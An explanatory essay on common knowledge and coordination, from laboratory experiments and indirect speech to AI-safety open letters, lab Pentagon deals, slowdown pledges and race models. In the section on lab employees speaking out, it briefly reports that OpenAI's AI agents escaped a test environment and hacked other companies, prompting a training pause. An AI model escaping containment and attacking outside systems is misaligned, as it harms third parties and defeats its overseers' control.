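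When a messenger told the baker the price and she had no reason to think the butcher knew it, only about 10% of participants chose buns. Just under half did in two other conditions, where the baker knew that the butcher had heard the price too. In one of these, the butcher didn't know that the baker knew the price. In the other, he knew that she did, but didn't know that she knew he had heard it. When a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone, about 90% chose buns. New Savanna's *Common/mutual knowledge in the laboratory* (2015) quotes slightly different round figures from Thomas for the results as a whole: 15% with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge.

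The middle figure is surprising because, by the reasoning of the electronic mail game, nobody in those two conditions should have made buns. In both, the baker knew of a gap in what the butcher knew. But choosing buns can still be sensible if enough butchers are likely to take the chance.

People may also be too quick to try to coordinate without common knowledge. In three experiments reported in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020), 802 participants played a two-person coordination game. They tried to coordinate even when they had only a few levels of shared knowledge and failure carried a heavy penalty.

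### From a public event to endless levels

A loudspeaker could make people cooperate without making them think about each other's beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker point out in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (2026) that corals, which have no beliefs, release their eggs and sperm together using the full moon as a cue. The paper's two studies therefore asked participants directly what people in a story would believe.

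In one story from Study 1, a car crashes in front of a garden that Edward shares with his neighbor Sally. In the public version, they are standing there together. In another version, Edward is alone, and Sally's roommate phones her to say that there was a crash and Edward saw it. Edward doesn't know about the call, so he has no reason to think that Sally knows he saw the crash. In a third version, the roommate then tells Edward about the call, so each knows that the other knows, but no more than that.

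Participants rated how certain they were that Edward was having various thoughts, from "A car crash just happened" to thoughts with two, four or six layers of knowing, which De Freitas and colleagues call embeddings. For example, "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash" has two embeddings. Among the 60 people analyzed, average confidence after a public event was 87.7% for the event itself and 76.2% for two embeddings. It fell only slightly further, to 74.1% for four and 72.5% for six.

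Nobody can follow a sentence with 18 embeddings, so for that case the researchers asked about justification instead. Participants read such a sentence and chose among three imaginary commentators. One thought Edward and Sally had the knowledge however long the sentence became, another thought they did not, and the third thought there was no way to tell. The question comes close to Lewis's definition, which requires only that people have reason to believe each level. After a public event, 63.3% sided with the first commentator, compared with 23.3% when only Sally knew that the other had seen the crash.

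Study 2 replaced the stories with cartoons, in case the wording had caused the difficulty. Two security guards in a library see a student spill coffee, either in full view of each other or from separate aisles. Of the 57 people analyzed, 89.5% accepted the 18-level belief as justified when the guards could see each other, compared with 17.5% when neither could see the other.

A guard who sees the spill from behind a bookcase has no grounds for any belief about what the other guard knows. Participants should therefore have rated such beliefs close to zero, but their average confidence was between 30 and 36%. Many people seem to infer "they both know that they both know" from "they both know". Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study. They assumed that two embeddings were justified when only one person knew about the other, until the third researcher caught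 the error.

So people do draw the inference that Chwe's account of ceremonies depends on, though not reliably. A perfect reasoner's pattern of answers accounted for only 12.6% of the variation between individual answers in Study 1 and 15.4% in Study 2. Both samples were small and came from online platforms, and participants had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. The 18-level question also helped them somewhat, because the first commentator states the general rule and they only had to agree with it.

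### Knowing without common knowledge

People sometimes try to avoid creating common knowledge. Pinker's favorite example is a driver stopped for speeding who wants to bribe the officer but doesn't know whether the officer is honest.

| The driver | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Ticket | Ticket |
| Offers a bribe openly | Goes free | Bribery charge |
| Hints at a bribe | Goes free | Ticket |

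The hint gives the driver the best result he can get from either officer, because an honest one can't prove what the driver meant. But people also hint when they have no law to fear and the meaning is obvious. Michael drives his colleague Lisa home after dinner and asks whether she would like to see the view from his balcony. If she declines, they both know what she has turned down, but she may wonder whether he thinks she took the invitation literally, and he may wonder whether she noticed his disappointment. They can go on behaving as colleagues, which would be much harder if he had asked her outright to come up for sex.

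Earlier theories of indirect speech assumed that people in a conversation are working towards a common goal. *Logic of indirect speech* starts from the fact that most relationships mix cooperation with conflict, so a speaker may gain by leaving something unclear.

James Lee and Pinker tested this account with several versions of Michael's invitation. They asked participants what Lisa thought, what Michael thought she thought, and so on. Participants became less certain with each further step when he hinted, but stayed certain throughout when he asked outright. In another experiment, Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker had people sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to judges they could see on a screen. The singers were much more embarrassed when they believed the judges knew that the singers could see them.

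The 2026 study suggests that a hint offers only limited protection. If people tend to assume more levels of knowledge than they have grounds for, Lisa may well treat the balcony invitation as if its meaning were common knowledge.

Pinker recalls in the preface to *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025) that he came to study common knowledge because he was interested in why people don't say what they mean. The book's main claim is that people need common knowledge to coordinate and so have a keen sense of it. Skeptic's *The Power of Common Knowledge* summarizes his argument that people create common knowledge by laughing, crying, blushing, making eye contact and speaking bluntly, and avoid it through innuendo, polite hypocrisy and ignoring obvious but uncomfortable facts.

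Pinker also applies the idea to "cancel culture", which he regards as censorship driven by a wish to stop certain ideas from becoming common knowledge. Michael Marshall, who reviewed the book for New Scientist (2025), thinks this may be partly right but that the chapter can't establish it. All of Pinker's examples come from the liberal left, although the right also cancels people, such as the Dixie Chicks after they opposed the invasion of Iraq. Pinker also doesn't discuss people who lost their standing because they had done real harm. A wish to punish them could explain the reaction without appealing to common knowledge.

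### What common knowledge costs

Large groups often fail to coordinate, even though people are so good at recognizing common knowledge. In "The Costly Coordination Mechanism of Common Knowledge", a March 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, Ben Pace argues that this is because common knowledge takes a lot of resources to create. He builds on Chwe's book and, like Chwe, begins by separating free-rider problems, which are prisoner's dilemmas with many players, from coordination problems such as the stag hunt. Only new incentives, such as penalties, will stop people from dodging taxes or athletes from doping, but better information can be enough to solve a coordination problem.

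Pace's examples are dictatorship, courtship and ritual. Citizens who would join a large revolt but not a small one need to know about each other, which is why a dictator censors the press. Chwe describes a subtler case from Egypt, where an attempt to raise the price of bread in 1977 set off riots. The government later made the loaves gradually smaller instead. People could see that their own loaf had shrunk, but not how many others had noticed. In courtship, people avoid making their interest common knowledge until they are confident of the answer, because an open rejection hurts. Pace later added that vagueness also leaves room for people who haven't made up their minds. Rituals make a community's rules common knowledge, so nobody who breaks a rule can plead ignorance.

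Some real cases involve both coordination and free riding. Someone who wants the dictator gone may still prefer to let others face the police, and better information won't change that. Conversely, Chwe points out that penalties against free riders usually depend on coordination too, since people will help enforce them only if others will.

Two people on a bus can create common knowledge with a glance, but doing so gets much harder as the group grows. Pace observes that people at a start-up can share a detailed picture of their product while they all fit in one room, but a large company has to settle for sharing its name, a mission statement and a few values. A religion that wants its members to share something richer asks them to spend half of every Sunday together, largely hearing things they already know.

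Pace thinks our feelings haven't adapted to the difficulty of coordinating large groups. Getting annoyed with a friend who keeps missing calls may work, because the friend can do something about it. People feel the same indignation when a whole country votes for bad politicians, and conclude that the voters must be stupid or wicked. But no voter can fix the problem alone, and letting them all know that enough others would switch takes enormous resources. He guesses that 99% of modern indignation is wasted. Large populations do sometimes change their conventions, as when revolutionary France introduced the metric system, but France had a government to organize the change.

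One of Pace's readers objected that agreement isn't worth much if people agree on something false. They may act together, each rightly confident that the others will too, and still end up worse off because they were wrong about what the action would bring. Such people have common belief rather than common knowledge, but common belief is just as effective at getting them to act. Lewis made a similar point with a harmless example. Suppose one friend tells another a story about two people who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street. If the friends are separated the next day, they may both go to Charles Street, whether or not the story was true. But if a crowd marches on the palace because everyone has heard that the soldiers won't shoot, it matters a great deal whether that is true.

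## Public statements on AI risk and a joint slowdown by labs and states

Since 2023, AI researchers and company employees have published several joint statements about the risks of AI, partly to create common knowledge. An open letter works much like the broadcasts Chwe studied, because anyone who reads the list of names can see that everyone else can read it too. But readers learn only who signed and what the text commits the signers to, which may not be enough for them to act together.

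### One sentence on extinction

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. In one sentence, its signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of AI, and the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared those concerns.

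Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the AI extinction statement. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and several professors at Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

If most researchers took the risk seriously but wrongly thought that most others did not (pluralistic ignorance), a list of well-known names is a good way to correct that mistake. Anyone who followed AI could now see that the heads of three competing companies had publicly acknowledged the risk, and each of the three could see the other two names. But the sentence left open how large the risk was and whether any of them would slow down if the others did, and the companies went on racing.

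### Google, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use AI models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI over the same terms. Employees of those two companies signed "We Will Not Be Divided," which asked both companies' leaders to refuse together. They argued that the Pentagon was making each company afraid that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

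About 200 people had signed the open letter by the evening of 26 February, four fifths of them from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* put the number at 450, about half of them anonymous, and the total later reached nearly 900. But OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, and Google did too two months later.

| | OpenAI | Google |
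|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of people in the US (added on 2 March) | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance, but not enforceable |
| Autonomous weapons | AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight, but not enforceable |
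| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps control | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

OpenAI's terms come from its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's terms come from Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) and Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

The companies gave in even though Anthropic's refusal was public and OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines. One reason is that the people who signed the letter weren't the people negotiating. Another is that the payoffs may not have been those of a stag hunt. A company that accepted the terms gained a contract, while the government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). If a company prefers to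 accept the terms regardless of what its rivals do, knowing their positions won't change its decision.

OpenAI disputes that it gave in. It says that its contract protects the same red lines better than Anthropic's original contract did, and that it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. Some staff and customers were not convinced. After a backlash that included a boycott and at least one resignation, Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic".

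By April, public knowledge of the other companies' positions had begun to work against the employees. Google could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so it would have been almost alone in refusing them.

Google's staff had won a similar fight in 2018, when thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says Google then closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organize. About 1,000 employees signed a new letter in 2026, but a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues hadn't heard of the letter and many didn't know about the deal, so the deal wasn't even mutual knowledge among staff.

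### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

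John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He added that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. An anonymous signature adds to the count but doesn't tell colleagues whom they can talk to. Many of the named signatories were senior, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of staff who had signed by that evening.

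| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The share for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because some Google signatories work outside DeepMind. Even at Anthropic, nine in ten employees hadn't signed, though some may not have got round to it.

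Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the organizers had got the wording right. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought it was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was likely to collapse, they would close it, not publish a statement that it could improve people's commutes. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", which readers might take to mean today's security failures when signatories meant human extinction. Since the statement was only that society "may need" more time, he thought the organizers could have openly mentioned an option to stop.

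Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's version was better but thought many people would not have signed it with the word "stop" in it. He wrote that the ambiguity was deliberate and let people sign regardless of what they thought of the risks.

Because the statement is ambiguous, it creates less common knowledge. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. His colleague Dean Ball signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. From the statement and its list of signatories, readers can tell that both want the tools for a slowdown, but not how many signatories would use them or when.

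OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that it would influence the US government, which doesn't want international bodies to have a say over important military technology. The reader argued that letters from employees work when they put pressure on the employees' own managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return.

### Should lab employees speak out?

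A year earlier, some people in the labs had thought a letter of this size was unachievable. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau addressed lab employees who privately consider the race unacceptably dangerous. Bagiński and Buteau argued that those who would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence should say so in public, because their silence makes it harder for common knowledge to form.

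In the comments, a supporter of this view argued that the silence misleads policymakers, because politicians who never hear lab staff say that the world would be better off without the race may conclude that the danger isn't real. The supporter thought even a dozen respected people speaking out inside one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say, and eventually what the heads of labs could say.

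A safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that missing common knowledge was the main obstacle. The researcher argued that Hinton and others were already publicly warning about AI, that many lab employees sincerely opposed a ban, and that a ban was politically unlikely. In the researcher's view, safety researchers who spoke out could also lose influence with senior managers. The researcher would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees had made the strong statement that everyone, including their own company, should shut down.

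The two sides disagree partly about what lab employees privately think. If most employees want a ban but each thinks few others do, speaking out could change a great deal. If they are divided, speaking out will mainly make the division common knowledge.

The July statement doesn't settle this, because its signatories asked for much less than a ban, and at least one wrote that he opposed stopping. Signing was also easier than it would have been in 2025. OpenAI had just revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. Signing with an employer's approval is weaker evidence of how much an employee would risk for the cause.

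### Is a slowdown a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well, since slowing down alone is the worst outcome for a lab in both games. The difference is that a lab that was sure all the others were slowing down would slow down too in a stag hunt, but would race ahead and win in a prisoner's dilemma.

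Lab leaders mostly talk as if they were in a stag hunt. Stephanie Chan of Google, who signed the July statement, noted that Hassabis and other prominent figures had publicly supported the ability to slow down. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide slowdown (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). A week later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably.

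How credible such statements are depends on which game the labs are playing. In the stag hunt with the payoffs used earlier, a lab that plans to race gets 1 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to lie about its plans. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 4 if the others slow down and 1 if they don't, so it gains by persuading them that it will slow down too. Rivals who don't know which game a lab thinks it is in therefore can't rely on what it says it will do.

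The same doubt applies to a lab that is ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his appeal. That doesn't make Amodei insincere, but a rival might wonder whether he would have made it if Anthropic had been behind.

Labs' actions are better evidence than their statements, but only a few such actions are known. Altman said that OpenAI had to pause training because its agents escaped, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a delay at Anthropic. Labs will evidently accept some disadvantage on their own, at least for a short time.

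Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordinating a pause is as hard as people assume. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and they are rich, powerful and clever. She suggests that if they decided together to pause, they could bring in the other people they need and work out how to police the agreement. She sees no obvious reason why they couldn't approach China's leader too.

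If the four are in a stag hunt, her argument is strong. They can create common knowledge by meeting in a room, without an open letter, and by Lewis's arithmetic cooperation is much more likely among four hunters than among a thousand. But they answer to investors, competition law may restrict what rivals can agree on, and other companies could carry on without them. One participant determined to race can be enough to prevent cooperation, because the others will expect to lose if they slow down.

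Employees face a similar problem. An Anthropic employee who commented on Bagiński and Buteau's post would probably have quit if many people at other labs had felt the same way about the race, but the employee didn't believe they did. Better information about how people at other labs feel could change a decision like that, but it wouldn't sway someone who mainly wants their own company to win.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation for the leading labs. A law can end the prisoner's dilemma between American companies by penalizing those that race. But he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far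 longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

### Conditional pledges and verification

A lab that would slow down only if the others did can say so at little risk, because it doesn't have to slow down if they refuse. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes protesters who demand that CEOs commit to a pause if everyone else does too. In a stag hunt, such pledges can solve the coordination problem, because once all the labs have pledged in public, each has good reason to expect the others to slow down.

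In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would still do better by breaking its pledge once the others had slowed down. Verification can change this. Suppose two labs have agreed to slow down, and inspectors would catch cheating with probability v, early enough for the other lab to start racing again. With the same payoffs as before, a lab that cheats gets 4 if it isn't caught and 1 if it is, for an average of 4(1 − v) + v = 4 − 3v. Keeping the agreement brings 3, so cheating is worse than complying once v is above 1/3. The labs are then in something like a stag hunt, and their pledges become believable.

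The required probability of detection rises quickly with the value of secretly winning the race. If that value were 30 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than 93% of cheats. Each lab must also be confident that its rivals trust the inspections, or it may expect them to cheat first.

Lifland wants the United States to go further than a conditional pledge and pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. A pause is more convincing than a promise because the United States gives something up by pausing, but if China raced on, the United States would have lost part of its lead. In that case, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

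States have so far managed something much weaker. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China said publicly, in broader terms, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

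Two leaders in the same room can have common knowledge of what they said to each other. But not all the officers who would have to carry out the agreement were there, and they have no shared text to consult. Either government can later deny that it meant what the other understood, just as a driver who only hints at a bribe can deny offering one. This deniability may have made the agreement easier to reach, but it makes it harder to tell whether anyone has broken it.

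### When information makes a race more dangerous

One drawback of verification is that inspectors who check whether a lab is slowing down may also reveal how far ahead it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how such knowledge affects a race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

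The model gives these results for two teams when each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 and each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster.

| What the teams know | Safety chosen by the winner | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 1 | 0 |
| Only their own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | Its lead over the rival, up to 1 | 42% |

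A team that knows neither side's capability gains too little by reducing safety. If it lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%, but its chance of winning without a disaster falls slightly below 50%. When both capabilities are public, the weaker team knows that it will lose unless it takes risks, so it abandons safety altogether. The stronger team can then maintain only as much safety as its lead allows, which is almost none in a close race.

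Public information can instead be safer than private information if losing matters less to the teams and they differ little in capability, though knowing nothing is still the safest. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that the harm from public information is largely limited to races in which a small lead makes victory much more likely. Where a small lead matters less, a team gains less by skimping on safety to get one.

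These models concern what labs know about their rivals' capabilities, whereas the open letters mostly show what people want. A lab has less reason to race if it learns that its rivals would also like to slow down, but learning that they are just behind may make it more inclined to race. Inspectors would therefore do best to show whether each side is keeping to the agreement while revealing as little as possible about who is ahead.
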